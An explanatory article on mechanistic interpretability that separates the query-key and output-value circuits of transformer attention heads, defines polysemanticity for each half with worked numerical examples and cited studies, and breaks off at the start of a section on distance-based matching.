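# Query-key and output-value polysemanticity in attention heads

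## How an attention head chooses where to look and what to copy

An attention head, a small component of the networks behind modern language models, determines which earlier pieces of text feed into the current one and what information moves from them. Either function can serve several unrelated purposes, which is called query-key polysemanticity for the first and output-value polysemanticity for the second. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer how trained networks compute their outputs, usually call such a head "polysemantic" without specifying which kind they mean.

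Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then predicts the next token. Much later work on heads builds on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's own vector. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Its length, d_model, ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

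Most transformers alternate attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions. Without it, a model would have to predict each next token from the current token alone. An attention layer runs many heads in parallel. Engineers usually write the layer as one large multiplication over the stacked results of all its heads, but Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this equals running each head separately and adding the outputs, so it makes sense to study a head by itself.

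### Two matrices in one head

A head has four weight matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The first three each map a residual-stream vector to a much shorter one of length d_head, often 64 or 128. W_Q produces a query at the attending position, while W_K and W_V produce a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with a key is the attention score for that key's position. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses those weights to average the values. W_O then expands the average back to d_model numbers, which the head adds to the stream.

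Queries, keys and values are convenient for computation, but the same head has a shorter description. The query is W_Q x_i and the key is W_K x_j, so their dot product depends on the two weight matrices only through the product W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. In the same way W_V and W_O only ever act through the product W_OV = W_O W_V. That leaves two lines:

A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j)

output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

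Here x_i is the stream at the attending position, x_j is the stream at a position it can attend to, and A_ij is the share of attention that i gives to j. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Real models also divide the scores by the square root of d_head and rescale each stream vector before it enters a head. This complicates the algebra, but the query-key and output-value computations remain separate. Many current models encode position by rotating queries and keys by angles that depend on token position, which is equivalent to using a different W_QK for each distance between tokens.

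W_QK appears only inside the softmax, so it affects only the attention weights, which determine where the head attends. W_OV appears only outside the softmax and acts on x_j alone, so it determines what the head copies from each token. The attending position affects only how much of that contribution it receives. Interpretability researchers call the two matrices the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

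Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify the separation. They imagine running a model once to record every head's attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the QK circuits have no influence, and if the model has only attention layers, its output is a linear function of the tokens, determined by the OV circuits.

The factored form limits what a head can express, which is easy to see in one-layer models. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit lets both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit turns an attended "keep" into a boost for both "mind" and "bay". W_OV doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head must also boost "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers frequently found such errors when they read the weights.

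### A worked example

Take the three tokens "Mary", "met" and "her", and give each a stream of only two numbers. Let the first number measure how strongly the token refers to a person and the second mark a lower-case word. These values are invented, as are the matrices:

W_QK = [0 0; 2 0]  W_OV = [3 0; 0 0]

The semicolon separates rows. This W_QK multiplies the attending token's lower-case number by the attended token's person number and doubles the result. This W_OV reads the person number, triples it and writes the result back to the same place. For the token "her", the calculation goes as follows.

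| Token | x_j | Score from "her" | e to the score | Weight | W_OV x_j | Weight × W_OV x_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (3, 0) | (1.996, 0) |
| met | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| her | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1.5, 0) | (0.367, 0) |

The last column adds up to (2.363, 0). The head adds this vector to the residual stream at "her", changing it from (0.5, 1) to (2.863, 1). Later layers can now read from that position that the text mentions a person.

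Changing one matrix at a time shows what each one does. If W_OV copies the lower-case number instead, the attention weights stay at 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, but the output becomes (0, 0.335). If we keep the original W_OV and set W_QK to all zeros, every score is zero and each token gets a third of the attention. The vectors copied from the tokens are still (3, 0), (0, 0) and (1.5, 0), so the output is their average, (1.5, 0).

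Both matrices in this example have rank one. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses, and the W_QK above uses a single pairing, lower-case on the attending side with person on the attended side. In a real head, W_QK and W_OV are d_model by d_model, but each is a product that passes through a bottleneck of d_head numbers, so neither can have a rank above d_head. With d_head at 64 or 128, their ranks can still be much higher than one.

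### Features, neurons and superposition

The example was easy to read because each coordinate had a meaning. The individual coordinates of a real residual stream have no special meaning, so researchers work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the stream that stands for one recognisable property, such as "this token is a newline", and the vector's length along that direction gives the strength of the property. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) collect evidence in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks represent many properties this way, though they say a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to find.

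Researchers have some reason to study the individual coordinates inside MLP layers, which they call neurons. A neuron is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. A well-known example in the image classifier Inception v1 fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

One explanation for such neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions or units to hold them. The 2022 paper demonstrates it in a tiny network storing five features in two dimensions. When the features are always active, the network gives the two most important a dimension each and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, which makes an active feature look like faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features seldom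 occur together, so the network can mostly filter out or tolerate the interference.

Features that overlap like this are hard to pick out by eye, so researchers usually separate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ b + Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions, b is a constant and most entries of z are zero. In *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features this way. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and stress that training rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction. A feature with a sensible label may still play no part in what the original model computes, which matters for any claim about a head.

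To find out whether something plays a part, researchers ablate it, which means removing or replacing that piece of the computation and measuring what changes. A large change is good evidence that the piece mattered in that setting. Seeing no change is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a redundant pathway can make up for the loss of a feature that the model uses.

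### Three common behaviours

Some heads behave regularly enough to have names. A previous-token head puts most of its attention on the position before the current one, largely regardless of which token is there. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe its OV circuit as turning a feature X at the attended token into a distinct feature, prev(X), meaning "the previous token was X". Because X and prev(X) are different directions, a position can represent both its own token and the previous one without confusing them.

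An induction head uses that information to continue a repeated sequence. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a previous-token head in an earlier layer has written prev(cat) into the stream at "sat". At the second "cat", the induction head's QK circuit matches "cat" in the query with prev(cat) in the key, so the head attends to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat". Its OV circuit then maps "sat" to a direction that makes the model more likely to output "sat". An induction head needs another head in an earlier layer, and Elhage and colleagues accordingly found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer models.

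Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a test. They fed a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and its output raised the probability of the token it attended to (copying). Prefix matching is a property of the QK circuit and copying is a property of the OV circuit, so the test measures the two circuits separately. The tokens were random so that the model couldn't predict them from knowledge of which words usually follow which. The team ran more than 50,000 head ablations across 34 transformers. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which is the improvement in prediction as a model gets more text to go on. For large models, their evidence was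 mostly correlational.

The match need not be literal. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined an induction head in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 that, in a poem, attended from the end of the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". To see why, they used attribution, which splits an attention score or a head's output into contributions from individual features. The largest contribution to the score came from a query feature for the vowel sound at the end of the line, paired with a key feature for a line break after a matching sound. The inexact matching was all in the QK circuit. On the output side, the head read "newline" and promoted "newline", as a literal induction head would.

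The third behaviour arises because the softmax makes the attention weights sum to one, so a head that finds no match must still attend to something. In most trained models the attention then goes to the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker. The head's value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at the marker, so the head adds almost nothing to the stream when it attends to the marker.

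Researchers have called this behaviour "null attention", a "no-op" and, most often now, an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues found that, in Meta's Llama 3.1 models, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which the first token took 46.7% of all attention in a 15-billion-parameter model. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes an experiment that gave surplus attention somewhere else to go by adding an extra learned score to every head's softmax. The extra score took much of the attention in some heads, but others kept using the first token as a sink.

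Barbero and colleagues think resting is useful because it stops the tokens' representations from blending into one another over many layers. When they removed the marker from Gemma 7B's input, the effect of changing a single word spread much further through the model. Resting also makes it hard to tell what a head does from its raw attention pattern, since the largest weight may correspond to almost no output. Elhage and colleagues therefore scale each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector when they plot a head's attention.

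The poetry head attends on a loose criterion and then copies literally. The equations also allow the opposite arrangement, or a head whose matches are unrelated to one another. Whether a head has one purpose must therefore be asked separately of its query-key and output-value matrices, because a head can be polysemantic in why it attends, in what it writes, in both, or in neither.

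## What it means for half of a head to do several jobs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, define a polysemantic head as one with "multiple unrelated roles" and estimate that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, qualify. They judged each head by the ten features it writes most strongly, so their estimate is about the output-value half, and they acknowledge leaving the QK circuits unexplained. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) uses ablation instead, and counts a head as polysemantic if removing it affects the model's handling of more than one visual feature, such as colour and shape. But the procedure sets the head's queries, keys and values to zero together, so a head that attends for two unrelated reasons and a head that writes two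 unrelated things would both qualify.

### Jobs as groups of feature pairs

To define polysemanticity for each half, we need pieces smaller than the head. Write the residual stream as a sum of features, where d_a is the direction of feature a and f_a(x_i) is its strength at position i. Multiplying out the attention score then gives one term for every combination of a feature at the attending position with a feature at the attended position:

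score_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(x_i) f_b(x_j) (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b)

The head's output expands in a similar way. If u_c is the direction of an output feature, the head writes this much along it:

u_cᵀ output_i = Σ_j Σ_b A_ij f_b(x_j) (u_cᵀ W_OV d_b)

The score is a sum over (query feature, key feature) pairs, and the output is a sum over (value feature, output feature) pairs. Both formulas leave out constants and any part of the residual stream the features don't capture. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use the sum for the score to explain why heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend where they do.

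A reason for attending is a group of related query-key pairs that raise the attention score together. A kind of content is a group of related value-output pairs that the head moves together. A head has QK polysemanticity if its strong query-key pairs fall into two or more unrelated groups, and OV polysemanticity if its strong value-output pairs do the same.

A feature pair with a large weight in W_QK may look strong but contribute nothing in practice, because its two features never occur in the same text. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the dictionary size, so nobody inspects them all. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, cut the list to 10,000 pairs for each output feature and ranked them in two ways, by weight alone and by estimated importance on a small sample of text. Ranking by importance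 identified more of the cases where the output feature was active, using fewer pairs, but also gave more false positives. So a researcher who reports that a head's strong pairs form two groups should also report how they ranked the pairs.

One side of a pair may also be constant. Kamath and colleagues found heads in which a fixed query-side term interacted with name features on the key side, so those heads generally tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

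The features that attract a head's attention can differ from those that supply the content it writes. Friedman and colleagues assume for simplicity that they coincide, but give a counterexample in a footnote, an output feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. In that case, position determines where the head attends, and the meaning of the attended word determines what it writes. So the number of reasons a head has for attending doesn't determine how many kinds of content it writes. The table gives an invented head for each combination.

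| QK half | OV half | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| One reason | One content | A closing bracket attends to its opening bracket, and the head writes the bracket's shape. |
| Several reasons | One content | A verb attends to its subject, and a word in a quotation attends to the quotation's first word. Either way, the head writes the attended word's language. |
| One reason | Several contents | A verb attends to its subject. The head writes whether the subject is plural and, separately, whether the text is a legal document. |
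| Several reasons | Several contents | A verb attends to its subject, and the head writes whether the subject is plural. A closing bracket attends to its opening bracket, and the head writes the bracket's shape. |

In the last example, the head writes different content for each reason it attends, even though W_OV doesn't depend on the attending token. This is possible because nouns have no bracket shape and brackets have no plural, so the attended token determines which content the head can write. A different head might attend for two reasons and write both contents in either case. It would belong in the same row of the table, but its jobs would be much harder to separate.

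### Many dimensions, one job

The rank of each half can be computed, but it doesn't count jobs, because a single job can take many dimensions or only one. A head that copies whatever token it attends to needs many dimensions in W_OV to keep thousands of tokens distinguishable, yet "copy the attended token" completely describes what it writes. A skip-trigram, which is a rule of the form "A … B predicts C", such as "keep … in" predicting "mind", needs only one dimension in each half.

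If real heads did only these two sorts of thing, rank might still be a useful guide. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for such a division in *Progress on Attention*, an April 2025 update from Anthropic's interpretability team. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, made of 100,000 features that each move one dimension of information, and grouped the features that used the same mixture of heads. A large group would suggest one attention behaviour that moves many dimensions. They expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying, but found a smooth power-law distribution of sizes, with no gap between small groups and large ones.

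The query-key half has the same problem. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a query feature for "Mary" interacted with a key feature for "token after Mary", and a query feature for names of aunts and uncles interacted with the same feature on the key side. The cross terms were weak. In a grid of the four contributions, with query features as rows and key features as columns, the two large numbers lie on the diagonal. If the grid had rank one, the other two numbers would have the same product as the large ones, so they could not both be weak. The rank is therefore at least two. But both pairs help locate the name that the model should repeat, so they look like two clues for a single reason to attend.

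Low rank doesn't guarantee a single purpose either. Suppose W_QK has one query direction and one key direction. If "verb" and "closing bracket" both overlap with the query direction, and "subject" and "opening bracket" both overlap with the key direction, the head attends for two unrelated reasons. It also attends from verbs to opening brackets, an error like "keep … in bay". A second dimension would remove the error. Extra rank lets a head do unrelated jobs without such errors and, as Luger and colleagues point out, without superposition.

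Rank also depends on training. Weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, lowers the rank of both W_QK and W_OV, according to Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*. In the simplified linear model they solve, decay reduces the strength of every independent direction by the same amount and eliminates the weakest ones. The size of the effect at ordinary settings is less clear. Kobayashi and colleagues report a significant reduction, but *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that the default setting leaves the matrices of a one-billion-parameter model close to full rank, and that a much stronger decay roughly halves the rank of W_QK. Rank is therefore not a reliable count of jobs. The stronger decay may remove some of the model's weak reasons for attending, but the lower rank can't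 show that it does, let alone that half of them are gone.

Luger and colleagues raise a related worry about tools that break an attention layer into units with one output direction each. These tools must split copying across many units, so a researcher who counts the units will find many kinds of content where there may be only one.

### When are two jobs unrelated?

The definitions depend on the word "unrelated", and whether two pairs are related depends on how finely one describes them. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that help it judge whether a statement is correct. When the model considers whether a banana is yellow, a query feature for yellow interacts with a key feature for banana. When it considers whether 18 + 5 = 23, a query feature for numbers five apart interacts with a key feature for "5". These pairs seem unrelated when described by topic, but the researchers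 tentatively conclude that these "concordance heads" do one general job, checking whether properties of the two tokens agree.

The kinds of content a head copies are also hard to count. In models slightly larger than their main examples, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. These could count as three kinds of content or as one, grammatical agreement.

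Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from one line break to an earlier one. They count these as three unrelated behaviours. But the tokenizer splits both the year and the word in two, so describing the first two behaviours as "join the pieces of a split item" would reduce the count to two.

The number of jobs a head does depends on how broadly a job is defined. Every head does one job if "move useful information" counts as a job, and almost every head does thousands if each pair of tokens counts as a separate job. Kissane and colleagues concede that they may have missed single-purpose heads whose common pattern lies at another level of abstraction. GPT-2 Small's head H5.10, for instance, can be described as a general "context" head or as a mixture of unrelated contexts. The count isn't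 arbitrary, but it needs a stated level of description, preferably one chosen by a test.

The most natural test is for a **shared template**, a single description that covers all of a head's strong pairs and also predicts its behaviour on new text. Without the prediction requirement, a description as vague as "attends to relevant things" would pass. Luger and colleagues say that they could check every example in a dataset against a precise enough description of a head, but that they lack one for the answer selection head, which they tentatively consider single-purpose.

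Even copying, the simplest template, is hard to state exactly. Elhage and colleagues detect it from the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps input tokens to output predictions through the OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own probability. But they warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to repeat. For example, the invented matrix [−1 −3; 3 5] has 2 as its only eigenvalue, but it maps (1, 0) to (−1, 3), so the first token lowers its own score.

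**Shared directions.** Another approach examines the geometry inside the head instead of relying on verbal descriptions. Two features that are nearly perpendicular in the stream may point the same way once W_K has compressed them, and the head then responds to them in nearly the same way. Luger and colleagues measured this for the head that handles split years and found that the features closest to a year feature were all about years, not long words or line breaks, as one would expect if the head uses separate directions for its different jobs.

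Other researchers find the directions by decomposing the head's matrices. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates low-rank parts of the query-key space in two open models, including some that encode semantic categories, and calculates how much each part adds to an attention score. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits a head's matrices into independent directions and reports that, in one head, different directions handle semantic separation, entity salience and the start of a sequence.

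These results show that one head can contain several independent computations, but the geometry doesn't establish that those computations are unrelated. Heads can use separate directions for closely related jobs. A copying head does this for separate tokens, and the "Aunt Mary" heads did it for two clues to the same name. The rank-one head with verbs and brackets, however, uses its only direction for jobs that seem unrelated.

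Luger and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by replacing the head with several heads that each perform one behaviour, then checking whether together they reproduce the original output. Unlike a template or a set of directions, a match would show that the behaviours can operate separately.

The two halves don't split equally well. If W_OV is the sum of two matrices, two heads that each have the original W_QK and one of those matrices will reproduce the original output exactly. Any W_OV can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, so every copying head can be split into as many pieces as the rank of its W_OV. But W_QK sits inside the softmax, where adding two scores multiplies their exponentials. Splitting W_QK between two heads would give each head its own softmax and add the results, which is a different calculation. The difference is small when only one reason to attend applies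 at a time, and large when attention depends on two clues together.

The head also may not be the right unit to split. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a whole layer's weights into learned components without regard to head boundaries. Most of the query and key components had nonzero weights in every head, and none lay entirely within a single head. According to the paper, this is weak evidence that the computations themselves span several heads, since confirming it would require understanding what the components compute.

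### A penalty that splits some heads and not others

If an OV half can always come apart, a test based on splitting needs some way to tell when a split is worthwhile. Jermyn and colleagues proposed one while training a wide attention layer, with many more heads than usual, to imitate an ordinary layer. They wanted each head in the wide layer to be simple, so they added a penalty to the training objective. For each head it is

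[nuc(W_QK) · nuc(W_OV)]^β, with 1/2 < β < 1

where nuc is the nuclear norm. Any matrix can be written as a set of perpendicular input directions, an equal number of perpendicular output directions, and a strength connecting each input to its output. The strengths are the singular values. The rank counts the ones that aren't zero, and the nuclear norm adds them up. If every nonzero singular value is one, the two are equal, as *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Success of the Nuclear Norm Heuristic* (2008) notes. Training can't easily reduce rank directly because rank changes only in whole steps, whereas the nuclear norm falls gradually as a direction weakens. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (2007) gives a stronger justification: among matrices with no singular value above one, the nuclear norm is the closest convex function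 that never exceeds the rank.

A single head that implements two independent skip-trigrams, "A … B predicts C" and "D … E predicts F", needs two query-key dimensions, to attend from B to A and from E to D, and two output-value dimensions, to turn A into C and D into F. If all the nonzero singular values are one, its penalty is (2 × 2)^β = 4^β. Two heads with one rule each have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, which is lower whenever β is above 1/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the same comparison holds for rules of any strength.

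An induction head that uses N dimensions to match tokens and M dimensions to carry content has a penalty of (NM)^β. Replacing it with rank-one heads would take one head for every pair of matching and content dimensions, because any match may have to move any token. Those NM heads would have a penalty of one each. Since β is below 1, (NM)^β is smaller than NM, so the induction head stays whole. Splitting only one half doesn't help, since M heads that each keep all N matching dimensions would have a total penalty of M × N^β, which is still more than (NM)^β.

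The same formula also covers heads that are mixed on only one half, a case the update doesn't work through. Suppose a head has two reasons for attending and one kind of content, like the invented head that writes a word's language. Its W_QK has a nuclear norm of two and its W_OV has a nuclear norm of one, so its penalty is 2^β. Two heads with one reason each would both need a copy of the content dimension, and their total penalty would be 2. Since 2^β is less than 2 for every β below 1, the penalty favors the single head. The calculation is the same for a head with one reason and two contents.

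The table below lists the costs at β = 0.75 for splits that give each head whole dimensions. For the induction head, the lowest-cost split of this kind moves one content dimension into a second head, which needs its own copy of all ten matching dimensions. The last three rows extend the update's two examples.

| What the head does | Cost in one head | Cost of cheapest split | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
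| Two independent skip-trigrams | 2.83 | 2 | Split |
| Induction with N = M = 10 | 31.6 | 34.8 | Whole |
| Two reasons, one shared content | 1.68 | 2 | Whole |
| One reason, two contents | 1.68 | 2 | Whole |
| Two reasons, both contents for each | 2.83 | 3.36 | Whole |

The penalty separates a head's reasons for attending only when the head writes different content for each. A head can have QK polysemanticity by the definition above, with two unrelated reasons for attending, and the penalty can still leave it whole because it writes the same thing for both. Such heads may not be worth splitting for some purposes, but leaving them whole doesn't help someone who wants to know why the head attended to a particular token. A head that stays whole under this penalty might do one job, or it might be polysemantic in one half or both.

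The result for a shared content assumes that the head reads the content from the same direction at every attended token, as it could with a feature for language. If the head instead reads from two perpendicular directions, A and D, and writes the same output C for both, W_OV still has rank one, but its singular value rises to √2. The penalty for the whole head is then (2√2)^β, which is below the total of 2 for the split heads only if β is less than 2/3. At β = 0.75 it is 2.18, so the penalty would favor splitting this head.

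Kobayashi and colleagues prove that when training settles at a minimum, ordinary weight decay on two factors, which penalises their squared sizes, is equivalent to penalising the nuclear norm of their product. Jermyn and colleagues use this fact to calculate their own penalty efficiently. For a whole head, weight decay therefore amounts to a penalty on nuc(W_QK) + nuc(W_OV), whereas Jermyn and colleagues penalise the product of these two norms. Two independent skip-trigrams have a total weight decay penalty of 2 + 2 = 4 whether they share a head or not, so weight decay alone gives no incentive to separate them. For two reasons with one shared content, the penalty is lower in one head (3) than in two (4).

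The product penalty has had only limited testing. Jermyn and colleagues found some heads in their wide layer that implemented particular skip-trigrams and others that appeared to perform induction, which is consistent with the arithmetic. But the results were always somewhat messy. They thought poorly optimised training was the most likely cause, and moved on to simpler experiments that each addressed one part of the problem.

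## How a head comes to attend for several unrelated reasons

The penalty that Jermyn and colleagues proposed can leave a head whole even when it attends for two unrelated reasons. One head can hold both reasons because its query-key matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

W_QK = Σ_k s_k u_k w_kᵀ

Here u_k is a feature of the attending token, w_k is a feature of the attended token, and s_k is a number that sets how much the pair raises the attention score.

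Each term is a matching rule. It multiplies s_k by the amount of u_k at one position and the amount of w_k at the other, so it adds nothing to the attention score unless both features are present. A head with several terms works roughly like a logical OR, because a match on any one term is enough to draw attention to a token.

A rule can also reduce attention if s_k is negative. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does this with places. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions (mean cosine +0.17), but the head's query and key weights change the mean to −0.47. The softmax depends only on differences between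 scores, so lowering the scores of a country's own cities has the same effect as raising all the others.

### Two rules in one head

Suppose an invented head has two rules of equal strength:

W_QK = 6 u₁w₁ᵀ + 6 u₂w₂ᵀ

Let the feature u₁ represent "verb", w₁ "the verb's subject", u₂ "inside a quotation", and w₂ "the quotation's first word". All four are unit vectors and are perpendicular to each other. The table gives the attention weights when the head can attend to eleven tokens.

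| Attending token | Scores | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Verb outside a quotation | Subject 6, ten others 0 | Subject 0.976 |
| Verb inside a quotation | Subject 6, first word 6, nine others 0 | 0.494 each |
| Verb inside a quotation that starts with its subject | Subject 12, ten others 0 | Subject 0.9999 |
| Verb outside a quotation, with a token that resembles a subject | Subject 6, lookalike 1.8, nine others 0 | Subject 0.964 |
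| Neither a verb nor in a quotation | Eleven at 0 | 0.091 each |

When only the verb rule applies, the quotation rule adds zero to every score, so the attention weights are the same as if the head had never learned the quotation rule. Reasons that rarely occur together can therefore share a head with almost no interference.

When two reasons apply at once and pick out different tokens, the softmax divides the attention between them. A verb inside a quotation gives its subject 0.494 of the attention, compared with 0.976 in a head that has only the verb rule, so the subject's content arrives at about half strength. If both rules pick out the same token, their scores add up and that token gets almost all of the attention. The two features then work as joint evidence, as the two clues did in the "Aunt Mary" heads.

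The lookalike in the fourth row has a cosine of 0.3 with w₁, so it scores 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. This lowers the true subject's share of attention by only about one percentage point, because the softmax amplifies the gap between 6 and 1.8. Long texts are a bigger problem. With a thousand other tokens at zero, a score of 6 gets only 0.287 of the attention, and it would take a score of about 10.6 to get back to 0.976.

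The matrix alone doesn't determine which rules a head has. Since the two strengths here are equal, the same W_QK is also the sum of a rule that matches u₁ + u₂ with w₁ + w₂ and a rule that matches u₁ − u₂ with w₁ − w₂, each at half the strength. Neither rule matches verbs to subjects. One needs to know which features occur in the stream to choose between the two descriptions.

Two terms may also reflect a single reason for attending. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes a 67-million-parameter model in which a rank-one query component responds to some forms of "to be". This component interacts with two key components, but these interactions have mostly overlapping roles.

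### When there are more rules than dimensions

The rank of W_QK is at most d_head, so a head can keep at most d_head rules completely separate, but it can hold more if some interference between them is acceptable. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) gives a construction for this. Each rule gets a random string of +1s and −1s of length d_head, and its query feature and key feature both map to that string. The dot product of a string with itself is d_head, while the dot product of two unrelated strings typically has a magnitude around √d_head.

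When d_head is 64 and scores are divided by √64 as usual, a true match scores 8, while a false one typically has a magnitude of about 1. With ten unrelated tokens in the context, the match gets about 0.994 of the attention, compared with 0.997 if the false scores were exactly zero. With a thousand, it gets 0.64 instead of 0.75. The number of available strings grows exponentially with their length, so this head could store far more than 64 rules.

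That calculation assumes the features are perpendicular in the residual stream. In practice, the stream stores more features than it has dimensions, and Adler shows that the resulting noise grows with the number of rules a head handles. If m tokens each have one other token to attend to, a single head built this way needs a key dimension proportional to (m/d_model)² log m. Splitting the rules among m/d_model heads reduces the total to (m/d_model) log m. In experiments with 256 items in a 32-dimensional stream, one head did much worse than several heads with the same total dimension. The result applies to this construction and doesn't rule out a more efficient single head.

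Even the efficient arrangement mixes rules, giving each head d_model of them. For 256 items in 32 dimensions, that means eight heads with 32 rules each. The pairings are arbitrary, so the rules within a head are unrelated. Adding heads reduces the number of rules in each, but rules still share heads.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a small, five-dimensional head to respond to between five and ten feature pairs of unequal importance. When the pairs outnumbered the dimensions, the most important pairs each kept their own direction, while the least important all shared the head's weakest direction. The head could confuse features from different pairs that shared this direction.

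In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a head had to find the token that matched its query on two independent hidden variables. When the head had at least as many dimensions as the two variables had coordinates in total, it kept the coordinates separate. When it had fewer, it compressed both variables, and coordinates of one interacted with coordinates of the other. The heads still reached 99% accuracy in most settings. The paper suggests that the compression works because the softmax gives most of the attention to the highest score even when the other scores are slightly wrong.

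In the contrastive-covariance experiment, crowding affected both variables. In Franco and colleagues' experiment, it affected the weakest pairs, probably because their pairs differed in importance and the two variables did not. The contrastive-covariance task also differs in that the head needs both variables to find one token, which gives it two clues but only one reason to attend. The experiment therefore shows how a head runs out of space, but not that it learned unrelated reasons for attending.

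### Priority rules and an off state

Two rules with unequal scores form an order of priority. Suppose a query gives tokens of type A a score of 9 and tokens of type B a score of 6. If one token of each type appears with nine other tokens that score zero, A gets 0.952 of the attention and B gets 0.047. If another zero-scoring token replaces A, B gets 0.976. The head therefore attends to A if it is present and otherwise to B, without an explicit test for whether A is there. This needs only one query-key dimension, since W_QK = u(9w_A + 6w_B)ᵀ has rank one.

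The priority depends on feature strength as well as the weights. An A feature at 60% of full strength scores 5.4, which is lower than the score of a full-strength B. A three-point gap gives the higher-scoring target about 20 times as much attention as the lower one, and a one-point gap gives it less than 3 times as much, so when scores are close the head spreads its attention across the targets instead of concentrating it on one.

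Franco and colleagues trained another head on what was in effect a priority list of four feature pairs, with target scores of 24, 21, 18 and 15. The head learned a separate direction for each pair. It is unknown how often language models use this kind of logic. Luger and colleagues raise the question and note that they examined only one attending token and one attended token at a time, which hides any competition among the attended tokens.

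One priority rule does seem common, in which a head attends to the first token when it finds no other match. The head in Gemma 7B that attends to a preceding apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text, is an example. We can add such an off state to the invented head by giving the first token a score of 4 for every query. When none of the other ten tokens match, the first token gets 0.845 of the attention. When a subject scores 6, the subject gets 0.864 and the first token gets 0.117. The first token's value vector is usually short, so that 0.117 mainly makes the head's output a little weaker.

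The off state also protects against weak accidental matches. If a lookalike scores 1.8 and everything else scores zero, the lookalike gets 0.377 of the attention. If the first token scores 4 instead of zero, the lookalike gets only 0.087. This matters more for a head with many rare reasons to attend, because on most tokens none of them applies, and without the off state the head would keep writing an average of unrelated content.

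*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes this pattern in heads that help a model solve "off-by-one" addition problems. Many of them attend to the marker at the beginning of the text, mostly from positions that don't affect the answer. A head could therefore look like a first-token head on most text and still have several matching rules that apply elsewhere.

### Matching at a particular distance

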